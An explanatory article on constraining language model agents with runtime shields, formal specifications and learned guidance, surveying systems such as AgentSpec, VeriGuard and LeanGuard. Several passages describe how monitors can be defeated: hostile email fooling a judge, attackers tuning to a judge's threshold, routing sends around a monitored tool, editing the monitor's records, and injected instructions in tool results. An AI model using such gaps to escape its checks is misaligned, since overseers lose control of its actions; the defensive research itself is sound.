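# Runtime shields and learned guidance as ways to constrain language model agents

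## How an agent acts, and where a rule can be applied

A language model agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results in a loop. The tools may search a database, edit files, send email or move money, so a wrong call can do irreversible damage. Runtime shields and learned guidance are two ways to keep these calls within rules while the agent is running, without retraining the model. A shield checks each proposed action against a specification, which is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what is allowed, and blocks or replaces any action that it forbids. Learned guidance acts earlier, using a score learned from data to shift the model's next-word probabilities toward safe continuations. Shields come from research on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, and learned guidance comes from work on steering the text that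 chatbots write. Some systems now combine the two.

### From tokens to actions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each numbered in the model's vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and queries the model again. The probability of token yₜ is written π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ are the tokens generated so far. The probability of a whole output is the product of these terms.

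An agent runs this process inside a larger loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for OpenAI's software agent Codex. The surrounding program assembles a prompt from its instructions, the tool definitions and the user's request, then samples a response from the model. The response is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool name and arguments. If it is a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One turn can run to hundreds of calls. Each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one, so the result of step 3 is still in the prompt at step 30, unless the conversation has grown too long and the program has condensed it.

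According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." Other code runs the operations, usually in the developer's application. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the operation and return the output to the model before the application receives a response. A check inside the application can therefore stop a money transfer before it happens, but not a server-side search.

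A tool call is a sequence of tokens, like any other model output. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, the model writes a header with the function's name, then the arguments (such as the location for a weather function), then a special stop token. The program running the model then stops sampling, runs the function and adds the result as a new message with the role "tool". When instructions conflict, the models are meant to give tool messages the lowest priority, below system, developer and user messages and the model's own. This ranking depends on the model applying it, because a tool result enters the same prompt as everything else, regardless of who wrote the text in it.

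### Where a rule can take hold

The earliest place to apply a rule is the model's distribution over next tokens. Whoever runs the model can set the probability of chosen tokens to zero and rescale the rest (masking), or shift probability towards some tokens without ruling any out. Developers already do this to control the form of an output. OpenAI warns that describing a format in the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it, and that developers who need a guarantee must write a grammar and enforce it during sampling. Rules about conduct are harder to apply here because a token is only a fragment of an action. When the model is writing the word "transfer", for example, it has not yet written an amount to compare with a limit. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system that masks the tokens of forbidden calls, treats a tool's name as unsafe only if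 every call with that name would be unsafe. These methods also need access to the model's next-token probabilities, which an agent's operator does not always have.

A rule can check the call after the model has finished writing it and before the program executes it, when all the arguments are readable and nothing has happened yet. Anthropic documents a check at this point for its coding agent, Claude Code. The program passes the tool name and arguments to a user-written script, which can deny the call. The documentation's example denies any shell command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a directory and everything in it. Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If the script returns nothing, the call still goes through the usual permission process.

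A rule can also act through the reason shown to the model when a call is blocked. The reason joins the prompt and so changes the probabilities of whatever the model writes next. The simplest version reports only that the call did not run. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a checker written in the proof language Lean, can also return the rules that the call failed and a hint in plain language, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange. Anand and colleagues return the passage of the manual that the call violated, together with a suggested call. The agent may ignore such text, so it does not enforce the rule and can only make a better second attempt more likely.

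### An assistant with two tools

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, uses the example of an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, `send_email(to, body)` and `transfer(to, amount)`. With a cap of $500 filled in, and in slightly adapted form, the assistant works under these rules:

- **Cap rule:** transfers to any one recipient total no more than $500 in a day.
- **Revocation rule:** after the user revokes the assistant's access, it sends nothing further, neither email nor money.
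- **Personal-data rule:** it never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list.

Suppose the assistant sent Ana $300 this morning and then emailed her a receipt. Those two calls and their results make up the trace, the sequence of tool calls and results so far in the task. If the assistant now proposes `transfer(Ana, 250)`, the cap rule forbids it because the total would be $550. The assistant could still send $250 to Ben today or to Ana tomorrow, because the cap applies separately to each recipient and each day. Whether a call is allowed depends on what came before it, so a specification has to describe allowed traces, not just list allowed calls.

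Specifications refer to the world through predicates, which are yes-or-no facts such as "access has been revoked" or "the recipient is approved". A program can compute every predicate in the cap and revocation rules exactly, using some arithmetic, a stored record of the revocation and a trusted clock. The clock must be independent of the agent, because an agent that supplied the date itself could start a new allowance whenever the old one ran out.

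The personal-data rule is different because only part of it is easy to check. The system can easily look up the recipient and find a phone number by its pattern. But the sentence "Ana's appointment at the oncology clinic has moved to Thursday" contains no number and still reveals that she may be ill. Such cases require a judge, meaning a fallible model that decides whether a predicate holds. In Ray's formal treatment, the judge scores each action and flags it when the score reaches a threshold.

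A judge can make two kinds of error. A miss is a forbidden action that the check lets through, such as sending the clinic email to a stranger. A false block is an allowed action that the check stops, such as sending an email about an invented patient in a training exercise. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. The two rates are easy to misread because the miss rate is a share of the forbidden actions and the false-block rate is a share of the allowed ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 emails break the rule, and the judge has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 5%. It stops nine of the forbidden emails and lets one through, but it also stops about fifty allowed emails.

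### Safety and liveness

For all that the personal-data rule depends on a judge, it has the same logical shape as the other two. Each is a safety property: a rule that something bad never happens, so that any violation shows up at a definite step. The formal definition is in Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, who treat an execution of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of such sequences. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside it has some opening stretch that no continuation can repair:

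σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every β, σᵢβ ∉ P

Here σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ, and β for any continuation. Once $550 has gone to Ana today, nothing the assistant does later can bring the day's total back under the cap.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider define it by the condition that every finite stretch α has a continuation β with αβ ∈ P. Suppose the user also wants a confirmation email to follow every transfer eventually (a version of Ray's example of a payment and a later confirmation). A trace with an unconfirmed transfer has not broken this requirement, however long it has run, because the email could be the next call. A check therefore can't find a violation at any step, including the one where the agent proposes the transfer, which is the only action in the example that can't be undone.

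But a rule with a deadline, such as "confirm within ten minutes", is a safety property, because it is violated at a definite time. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the parallel case of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. Without a deadline, a system can instead check for a required step when the agent tries to end the task. Anand and colleagues treat ending the task as a call like any other, and their system blocks that call while a required step is still missing, up to a preset number of calls.

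Rules can also conflict. If the user revokes access right after a transfer, one rule requires the assistant to send Ana a confirmation and the revocation rule forbids it. Whatever the assistant does next, it can't satisfy both, even though it has done nothing wrong. It is normal for requirements to combine safety and liveness in this way, since Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

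To write such rules down, engineers often use a temporal logic, which adds operators about time to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". The operators that Anand and colleagues use cover the whole example:

- **Always** (G, for "globally"). G(total ≤ 500): at every step, the day's total for the recipient is at most $500.
- **Eventually** (F). F confirmed: at some step, the confirmation email goes out.
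- **Not until** (W, for "weak until"). ¬personal_email W approved: no email with personal data goes to the recipient until the recipient is on the approved list.

"Weak" means that approval need not come, and if it never does, the ban stays in force. The "until" that Alpern and Schneider discuss requires the awaited event to happen, so it combines safety and liveness. The operators can also be nested, as in the revocation rule G(revoked → G ¬send), which forbids sending anything once access has been revoked. A program has to track the not-until formula separately for each recipient. Otherwise, approving Ben as a recipient would allow email about Ana's health to be sent to anyone. Sankar and colleagues instead write rules about the past, with operators such as "once" (a matching event occurred earlier) and "since". This suits a check before execution, which can use only past events.

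### Two positions

People who favor shields begin with the guarantee. Könighofer and colleagues compute a shield from a specification and a model of the environment, and can then prove that the agent stays within the specification, provided that the environment model captures everything relevant to safety. The specification is independent of the agent's goal, which keeps safety and performance separate. They also stress that a shield interferes little, because it leaves safe actions alone. For tool-using agents, Sankar and colleagues say that the agent cannot cause a change the policy denies if the checker's observations match the real state of the environment and every consequential call passes through the checker. This holds whatever the language model's reasoning was, but only relative to a specification that people have reviewed.

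Advocates of learned guidance want to preserve the output that the base model, the model without any shield or guidance, would have produced. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, write about text responses, not tool calls. They judge each partial response by a value function, the probability that the finished output will be safe given the text so far, and train a classifier to estimate it. Several earlier methods use such a score for tilting, which multiplies each token's probability by an exponential of the token's score. They object that an external classifier that merely blocks a bad response "does not determine what should be generated instead", while a steered model goes on writing. They count every intervention on an output that would have been safe against a method, because it can harm helpfulness, coherence and style.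 Both camps therefore want to interfere as little as possible, but advocates of shields measure this by whether every permitted action passes, and advocates of guidance by how close the outputs stay to those of the base model.

Shields and learned guidance differ first in how they handle vague rules. Formalization, the translation of rules from ordinary language into a specification, is easy for the cap rule, hard for "do not share personal data", and harder still for "be discreet". A shield can use a judge to evaluate a predicate it cannot compute, but its guarantee then holds only as far as the judge is right. A learned score can capture distinctions that appear in examples but that nobody has managed to put into a rule, though nobody can tell from the score what it forbids.

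Researchers also disagree about how blocking affects the task. After a refused transfer, the assistant may ask the user, wait until tomorrow, repeat the same call until it runs out of steps, or send the money to Ben and ask him to pass it on to Ana, which the cap rule allows. Anand and colleagues object to shields that only block, because a refusal doesn't show the agent how to make progress. Ray also sees a measurement problem. Blocking changes what the agent proposes next, so an agent's behavior without a shield may be a poor guide to its behavior with one. Token-level guidance can avoid the refusal, though it may alter calls that no rule would have stopped.

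The assistant may also receive hostile input, because it reads email and anyone can write to it, including someone who claims that an administrator has already approved a new recipient. The claim does not change the running total or the approved list, so it does not affect a shield that takes its facts from those records. A judge that reads the message is more vulnerable, as is a learned score that depends on the same text; Ray considers an attacker who knows the judge's scoring function and its threshold. However, a first transfer of $499 to a thief's account breaks none of the assistant's three exact rules, so even a shield that enforces them perfectly will allow it. A score trained on earlier thefts might make that call unlikely, unless the thief has also learned what the score responds to.

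## The case for shields: blocking by a formal specification

Engineers first proposed shields for computer hardware, where some designs had become too complex to verify. Software that generates a correct design automatically did not solve this, because it needs a complete specification, which can be as hard to write as the design itself. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) suggested leaving the design as it is and attaching a small component, the shield, that watches the design's inputs and outputs and immediately corrects any output that would break one of a few critical rules. The shield's builder has to know those rules but not how the design works inside. The method therefore suits parts from another company, and a certifier can examine the shield instead of the whole system. The same argument applies to language model agents, because a spending cap can be written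 in one line, while proving that a large neural network will respect it is far harder.

Bloem and colleagues' main example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never have green at the same time, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches and for a moment before green passes from one road to the other. A component that always showed red would satisfy these rules but stop all traffic. They therefore require minimum interference as well as correctness, meaning that the shield changes an output only if it has to, and as little as possible. The controller then keeps its other good qualities, such as timing the lights to suit the traffic. Their tool produced a shield from the rules alone in a fraction of a second.

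### Searching backward from harm

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, extended the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. They compute the shield from a model of the environment, which can be coarse but must include everything the real environment might do. The model may also include behavior that the real environment never shows, but this makes the shield stricter.

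The computation models a game between the agent and the environment. The agent picks an action, the environment responds, and the two moves determine the next state. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. If the agent can win against the worst possible responses, it can stay safe whatever the environment does, so the method doesn't require assuming that the environment is hostile.

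The game matters because the last chance to prevent harm can come long before the harm. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake well before the edge. The email assistant can get into a similar position. Suppose its mail tool has an extra function, `schedule_email`, which places an email in an outbox. The mail provider sends it later, at a time nobody else controls, and nobody can recall it. The outbox holds one email. In each round the assistant waits or makes one call, and then at most one outside event happens: the user revokes access, or the provider sends the queued email. The revocation rule forbids any email from going out after the user has revoked access. This game has five states:

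- **Ready:** the assistant has access and the outbox is empty.
- **Queued:** the assistant has access and an email is in the outbox.
- **Revoked:** the user has revoked access and the outbox is empty.
- **Stranded:** the user has revoked access and an email is still in the outbox.
- **Violation:** an email has gone out after the revocation.

The table lists the states that can follow each choice, depending on the outside event.

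| State | wait | `send_email` | `schedule_email` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Ready, Revoked | Ready, Revoked | Ready, Queued, Stranded |
| Queued | Ready, Queued, Stranded | Ready, Queued, Stranded | unavailable |
| Revoked | Revoked | Violation | Stranded, Violation |
| Stranded | Stranded, Violation | Violation | unavailable |

The algorithm works backward from Violation. It first searches for states in which every available choice might lead to Violation, finds Stranded, and adds it to the set of dangerous states. The second search adds Queued, because whatever the assistant does there, the user may revoke access and leave the email stranded. The third search adds nothing, since waiting in Ready leads only to Ready or Revoked, and waiting in Revoked changes nothing. The algorithm then stops. The remaining states, Ready and Revoked, form the winning region, the set of states from which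 the agent can avoid harm forever.

In general, let D₀ be the set of unsafe states. Each pass computes

Dᵢ₊₁ = Dᵢ ∪ { s : for every action a available in s, some response leads into Dᵢ }

until the set stops growing. The winning region W contains all the other states, and an action is safe in a state of W if every possible response leads back into W. So in Ready the shield permits waiting and `send_email` but forbids `schedule_email`, and in Revoked it permits only waiting. Scheduling an email from Ready breaks no rule at the time, so a checker that looked only for immediate violations would let it through.

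The result depends on which actions the agent has. If the mail tool also had a `cancel` function that always worked, the assistant could leave Stranded by canceling the email before the provider's next chance to send it. Neither Stranded nor Queued would then be dangerous, so the shield would permit scheduling from Ready. It would require a particular action only in Stranded, where the assistant would have to cancel the email.

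The game can represent numerical quantities in the same way. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a controller must keep a 100-liter water tank from overflowing or running dry. Up to two liters can flow in per second, and after opening or closing the valve, the controller must wait at least three seconds before changing it again. The shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 liters, because six more liters could flow in before the controller may close it. The game for this tank has 602 states.

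The search takes time proportional to the size of the graph of states and moves, according to Könighofer and colleagues. The graph can be enormous because every extra fact that the model tracks multiplies the number of states. Designers therefore leave out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination. The best current methods handle billions of states, but Könighofer and colleagues expect real applications to need far more.

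### Before or after the agent chooses

In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions and the agent picks one. In post-shielding, the agent picks first, and the shield replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. Under pre-shielding, an assistant in the Revoked state would get a list containing only "wait". Under post-shielding, it could still propose an email, but the shield would replace the email with "wait".

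Pre-shielding lets the agent make the final decision, but the agent has to be able to take a list of safe actions as input. Post-shielding also works with an agent that no longer learns and doesn't know about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent rank several actions, so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one instead of an arbitrary substitute. They also warn that the shield has to stay in place after training, because an agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions if the shield always replaces them.

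When a shield replaces an action, the agent's internal state may no longer match what happened. Bloem and colleagues address this for the traffic lights. After correcting a forbidden output, their shield tracks every state that a permitted output would have led to, and drops those that later outputs rule out. It may deviate from the controller for at most k steps after a violation. If the controller makes a second error during that time, the shield still enforces the rules but no longer limits how much it deviates.

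Researchers call a shield permissive if it leaves safe actions alone. Alshiekh and colleagues prove a strong form of permissiveness, namely that any shield that is correct for all environments fitting the model must block every action that theirs blocks. When their shield blocks an action, the environment could force a violation after it through some sequence of responses that the model permits. If every permitted response has some chance of occurring, the action creates a risk of violation that no later choice can remove. Nothing observed so far rules out that the agent is in such an environment, so a shield that allowed the action would not be correct for all environments fitting the model.

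"Safe" in this proof means safe in the worst case the model allows. The shield will forbid scheduled email even if the user never intends to revoke access. A more detailed model can reduce such blocks, but someone has to build it and show that it is correct.

In the published demonstrations, shields reduced performance only slightly or even improved it. Könighofer and colleagues trained a simulated drone to deliver packages while a second drone tried to collide with it. The shielded drone never crashed, and it reached a similar reward in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, avoiding the other drone. In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, a shielded car never crashed, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The researchers could model these small environments exactly or nearly so. The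 results show that the method provides the guarantees proved for it, but not how hard it is to write an accurate model of an office or a bank.

### Accepting a small risk

A worst-case shield is of no use where every option carries some risk. Sensors occasionally fail, for example, and if the model lets them fail at every step, no action may count as safe. The alternative is to replace the environment's free choices with probabilities. Könighofer and colleagues then call an action safe if, after it, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most a threshold ε. The shield finds that lowest probability by working backward from the horizon:

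xₕ(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · xₕ₋₁(s′)

Here x is 1 in unsafe states, x₀ is 0 in all other states, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. Because it takes the minimum, the calculation assumes the safest possible behavior from then on.

The shield looks only h steps ahead because small risks add up. An accident with a tiny chance at every step will almost certainly happen eventually, so a shield with an infinite horizon would be nearly as strict as a worst-case one. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) add in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that a learned model's errors also accumulate over longer horizons.

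Jansen and colleagues use a relative threshold instead of a fixed ε. Their shield permits an action a if

δ · risk(a) ≤ risk of the safest action

for a number δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the smallest available risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent can't get stuck. But the same setting that permits a 2% risk when the safest action carries 1% also permits 40% when the safest carries 20%. A fixed threshold would reject both actions in the bad situation, leaving the designer to supply a fallback, such as landing the drone.

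Jansen and colleagues tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. They reduced one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹² by leaving the dots out of the safety model. Their shield looked ten steps ahead, and its guarantee covered only those steps. Over 300 training games in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of wins from 4% to 84%. With two ghosts in a larger maze, the share rose from 4% to 40%, and with three, from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the player never won with or without the shield, though its average score rose from −129 to 340. They explain that with three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead is not enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

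Könighofer and colleagues give a small example of a further weakness. In each of four steps, an agent chooses between action A, which is harmless, and action B, which leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification limits the total probability of reaching a bad state to 0.1, so the agent may take B at most once. At the first step the shield permits B, because the agent could still meet the limit by choosing A from then on. If nothing bad happens, the same reasoning applies at the second step, and the shield permits B again. An agent that takes B every time reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, even though the shield permitted each action.

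A designer could make the shield count the risks that the agent has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues regard this as hard to compute and overly cautious, since the shield would keep restricting the agent because of past dangers that never materialized. Forbidding B works in this example, but in general it can leave the agent with no permitted action. Könighofer and colleagues judge each step afresh, so ε limits the risk ahead at each decision, not the risk of the whole task. If an agent makes hundreds of calls per task, the total risk could therefore far exceed ε.

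Tolerating some risk can still improve performance. In another of their experiments, a drone had to fly past buildings in gusty wind. A shield with ε = 0 sent it on a long detour around a building, which lowered its final reward. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, the drone flew between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls. It learned faster and earned more reward than with the strictest shield or no shield, though lower thresholds produced fewer crashes.

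### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor can't enforce every rule, however good the model is. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it when it is about to break a rule, and proved that they can enforce only safety properties. A monitor observes only one execution, and only the steps taken so far. It can't allow a forbidden beginning just because later steps might make up for it, since the program might end first. It must also reject any violating execution after finitely many steps, and only safety properties guarantee that this is possible.

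This excludes the liveness requirements described earlier and some confidentiality rules. Whether a program leaks a secret can depend on what it would have written if the secret had been different, and no single execution contains that information. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that prevents the leak, such as Schneider's example of forbidding all messages after a file is read. That rule would stop an assistant from leaking Ana's medical record by email after opening it, but it would also block harmless emails, such as one to Ana about lunch.

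Monitors also can't enforce some safety properties. A monitor can't enforce "confirm within ten minutes" because it can't stop time from passing. If the limit is ten execution steps, the monitor can prevent a violation by halting the program. Basin et al. (2012) later refined Schneider's setting to overcome several of its limitations. The refined theory distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from events that it can only observe, such as the passing of time.

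Ray adapts these results to agents, whose tool calls are often irreversible and contain data with unlimited possible values, such as names and amounts. Ray's gate allows, blocks or replaces each call before it runs, based on the calls already executed, the proposed call and a fixed set of predicates, which Ray assumes are correct. The gate is sound if the executed calls never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never changes a sequence of proposals that obeys the rule. Soundness alone would be trivial to achieve, since a gate that blocked every call would be sound.

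Theorem 1 in Ray's paper states that a deterministic gate can be both sound and transparent for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property and the kind of machine the gate runs on can recognize which traces are still allowed. That machine has finitely many internal states, some stored values and a set of counters, for instance one per recipient. One direction of the proof constructs a gate that runs the recognizer alongside the agent and refuses exactly those calls that would take the recognizer into a forbidden state.

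For the other direction, suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite sequence of calls breaks the rule, even though each of its finite beginnings could still be continued in a way that obeys it. Let the agent propose that sequence one call at a time. At every step, the calls so far, including the new one, are also the beginning of an allowed sequence, so a transparent gate has to let the new call through. The gate therefore executes the whole forbidden sequence, which contradicts soundness. Ray shows that a gate cannot avoid this by replacing calls or making random decisions.

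A rule might require that every payment is eventually confirmed. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide whether to allow it before knowing whether the agent will confirm it. The gate must not block a payment that the agent is about to confirm, but if it allows one that the agent never confirms, the money is gone and the rule is broken.

An older theoretical model, the edit automaton, can enforce this rule by holding the payment until the program proposes the confirmation, then releasing both. Ray's gate cannot do this because it must decide whether to allow each call when it arrives. Holding calls would also fail for many agents, because they wait for the result of a payment before writing the confirmation. A simpler solution is to change the tools so that a single function makes the payment and sends the confirmation, and guarantees that both happen or neither does. The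 gate then only needs to forbid separate payments, which is a safety property. Some newer shields also handle liveness inside the model's token distribution, using methods described later.

### Finding rules that never fire

Before relying on a specification, its writer would like to know whether it can block anything. For example, a rule that limits transfers marked both "internal" and "external" will never block anything if no transfer can have both marks, and the operators would wrongly believe that it protects them.

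Whether an algorithm can detect such rules depends on the language they are written in. Ray proves that no algorithm can do so for every specification in a language with two counters that rules can raise, lower and test for zero. A program that uses only two such counters can imitate any computer program. Ray turns each two-counter program into a specification that blocks something exactly when the program halts, and no algorithm can decide whether every such program halts.

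Ray also describes a more limited language in which the check always works. Its counters can only go up. A rule may compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number but not with another counter, and a rule about one recipient may use only that recipient's record. Under these restrictions, the check needs only a finite search. For a cap of $500, all totals above $500 have the same effect, so the program can treat them as a single value. It can also consider just one recipient, because if the assistant can exceed anyone's cap, it can do so with transfers to that person alone. The problem is in PSPACE, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the size of the specification, though the running time may grow much faster.

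The assistant's cap and revocation rules both fit this language. The cap can reset daily because each combination of recipient and day gets its own counter, starting at zero. Quotas and "log in before you read" rules also fit. A cap that refunds can lower does not fit, and neither does "never refund more than the customer has paid", which compares two running totals. A gate can still enforce such rules at runtime by keeping the totals, but whoever writes them loses the assurance that some program can analyze any specification in the same language. Even where the check works, it finds only rules that never block anything, so it misses rules that block the wrong things.

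### What the guarantee assumes

All these proofs depend on the world model. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the agent wins whenever the environment does something the model excludes. This is deliberate, because nobody can compute a defense against behavior they have not described, but it means the guarantee ends the first time the model is wrong. If the model of the mail tool left out the delay between queuing an email and sending it, the shield would permit scheduled email, and every theorem about the shield would still hold.

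The predicates have to be correct too. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep a drone out of every state labeled "collision" but can't make the vision system recognize an obstacle. Ray likewise says that a gate is certified only relative to its predicates, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover errors made by the judge in the personal-data rule.

Every action also has to pass through the shield. Schneider observes that a rule about sending messages works only if its author has found all the ways to send one, some of which may lie deep inside the system. An assistant with two tools has few ways to send a message, but an agent that can run arbitrary commands on a networked computer might send an email without calling `send_email`. Schneider also requires that the monitored program be unable to change the monitor's records. A shield that kept the day's transfer total in a file the agent could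 edit would violate this requirement.

Finally, the agent must always have a safe action available. Könighofer and colleagues state that no shield exists otherwise, and that the practical answer is to relax the safety requirement if possible. In Ray's model, blocking a call is always safe because it has no outside effect and so can't break a rule. This assumption fits tools whose only effects come from the calls themselves, though Ray notes that the model leaves out delays and the agent's retries after a block. It doesn't fit the outbox, because the provider will still send an email stranded there even if the shield blocks every further call.

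## Shields built for tool-using language models

The shields described so far find danger by searching backward through a model of the environment. Nobody has such a model for an office assistant. It would have to cover everything that users, correspondents and mail servers might do, and even the list of actions has no end, because `transfer(to, amount)` accepts any name and any amount. As Ray notes, classical shields assume a finite model and facts that a program can check exactly, and tool-using agents often provide neither. Shields for these agents therefore skip the search. They compare each finished call with the rules and with a record of what has happened so far, then run it or stop it. (Agent-C and MENTOR apply rules earlier, while the model is still writing the call.)

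Without the search, the shield cannot identify actions that lead to harm later. In the outbox example, a person would have to notice that `schedule_email` is dangerous and write a rule against it.

The rules usually start as prose, such as a company's service manual, and someone has to formalize them. For *Soteria* (2026), He, Desai and colleagues spent a few hours formalizing each of three sets of policies, which became 24, 33 and 41 formulas. They later had to correct some formulas and add others. Generic rules would save this work, but they fit specific tasks poorly. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a replay of recorded runs in which generic rules flagged about 70% of attacks on agents, but also 29.3% of the harmless runs in AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks.

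### A trigger, a condition and a response

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules by hand. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, so the payment should go through, but a new colleague might have the same name. The rule's trigger is any transfer the agent is about to make. Its condition, which a short function evaluates, is that the recipient is not a verified family member. If the condition holds, the enforcement action is to ask the user.

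A rule can also fire when the agent declares its task finished or when the environment changes, such as when a car detects a pedestrian. Besides asking the user, the rule can end the task, run an action that the rule's author chose in advance, or tell the model about the violation and let it plan something else. Ending the task works whatever the model does, while replanning depends on the model's second plan being better than its first. If no rule fires, the call goes ahead, so AgentSpec protects only against dangers that somebody has written a rule for.

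Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent. They gave a programming agent 750 requests for risky code, such as a script that posts sensitive files online. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. Most of the unflagged programs came from two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw the prompt requested. The researchers, standing in for the user, then judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run.

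A simulated household robot received hazardous instructions in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the tasks in a category. With rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. A driving agent obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios.

The checks add almost no time to a run. Evaluating the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds on average for the programming agent, whose runs lasted 25.4 seconds, and 1.11 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs lasted 9.82 seconds. Loading a rule took another 1.42 milliseconds. Asking the user or the model takes far longer, but happens only when a rule fires.

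However, Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from the benchmarks' own descriptions of the risks. Their results show that the language can express such rules and that enforcement works once a rule exists, but provide little evidence about dangers that nobody described beforehand. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught 87% of the risky code, though one of its rules for the robot banned pouring altogether.

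He and colleagues later compared AgentSpec with their own system on airline and retail customer service tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, AgentSpec reduced violations from 11 to 7 over 50 airline tasks and from 17 to 13 over 114 retail tasks. The cost per airline task rose from $0.32 to $0.34. On a third benchmark, with long tasks involving files and documents, two of the four models had slightly more violations with AgentSpec than without it.

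### Proving the policy code

The condition in a rule is code, which can have bugs. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the code, then tries to prove it correct before the agent starts work. The user describes the policy in ordinary language. The model turns the description into a Python function that allows or denies an action, and separately into logical constraints that the function must satisfy. It also lists ambiguities for the user to resolve, or picks the most plausible reading if no user is available.

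After a round of automatic tests, a verifier called Nagini tries to prove the statement

{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the conditions C_pre hold when the policy function p starts, p will finish and the conditions C_post will then hold. If the proof fails, the model receives the verifier's error report and revises its work, up to a fixed number of attempts.

For the cap rule, C_post could state that the function allows a transfer only if the day's total, including the new amount, is at most $500. A proof would cover every possible amount, which no set of tests can do. It would not show that the user wanted a $500 limit, or wanted it applied per recipient, because a model also wrote the constraints. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the verification is only as sound as the user's check of those constraints.

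Errors can also enter at runtime. The function needs a recipient and an amount, but the data about the agent's action may be unstructured text, so a language model extracts the arguments. If it extracts 50 when the agent wrote 250, the verified function will approve a transfer that breaks the cap, even though the function itself is correct. This step also adds a model call to every check. Miculicich and colleagues call the runtime stage lightweight, but they report no figures for its delay or cost.

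VeriGuard was tested on a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the user's prompt, in tool results, in the agent's memory or in its planning. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 51.9% of attacks succeeded without a defense and none succeeded with VeriGuard. The share of its original tasks that the agent completed under attack rose from 42.1% to 63.3%. With Claude Sonnet 4, VeriGuard again stopped every attack, but task success under attack fell from 89.0% to 85.1%.

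A simpler defense, asking a language model directly whether each action complied with the policy, also stopped every attack. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, though, it left task success at only 40.2%, so VeriGuard's advantage on this benchmark was that it interfered less with legitimate work. It is unclear how much formal verification contributed, because when the researchers added the stages one at a time, attack success reached zero before they added that one.

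Results depended heavily on how the shield responded to a violation. Ending the whole task stopped every attack but left every task unfinished. Stopping only the offending tool call let the agent complete 44.6% of its tasks. Telling the agent which policy it had violated and asking for a new plan raised this to 62.1%, but 11.9% of attacks succeeded because nothing forced the agent to comply. Stopping the call and also asking for a new plan in this way produced the 63.3% above.

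VeriGuard was most accurate when the rules were clear-cut. It classified every request correctly in a test of who may read which hospital records. On rules about which users may do what on websites, its accuracy was 95% to 97%, depending on the model, and most of its errors were blocking actions that the rules allowed.

### Denying by default

In LeanGuard, the checker by Sankar and colleagues, no language model decides whether a call complies. People write the policy in Lean, a language that can hold both a program and proofs about it. A policy contains three kinds of rule: permits, requirements and prohibitions. LeanGuard applies them to a context c, which consists of the proposed call, facts from the application's records and the history so far:

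allow(c) ⇔ some permit holds ∧ every requirement holds ∧ no prohibition holds ∧ no evaluation error occurs

Only the rules that apply to a call affect LeanGuard's decision. At least one permit must hold for the call to run, so LeanGuard denies any tool that the rule writers didn't consider, whereas AgentSpec would let it run. A broad permit, such as "the assistant may make transfers", can't override an unmet requirement, such as the cap.

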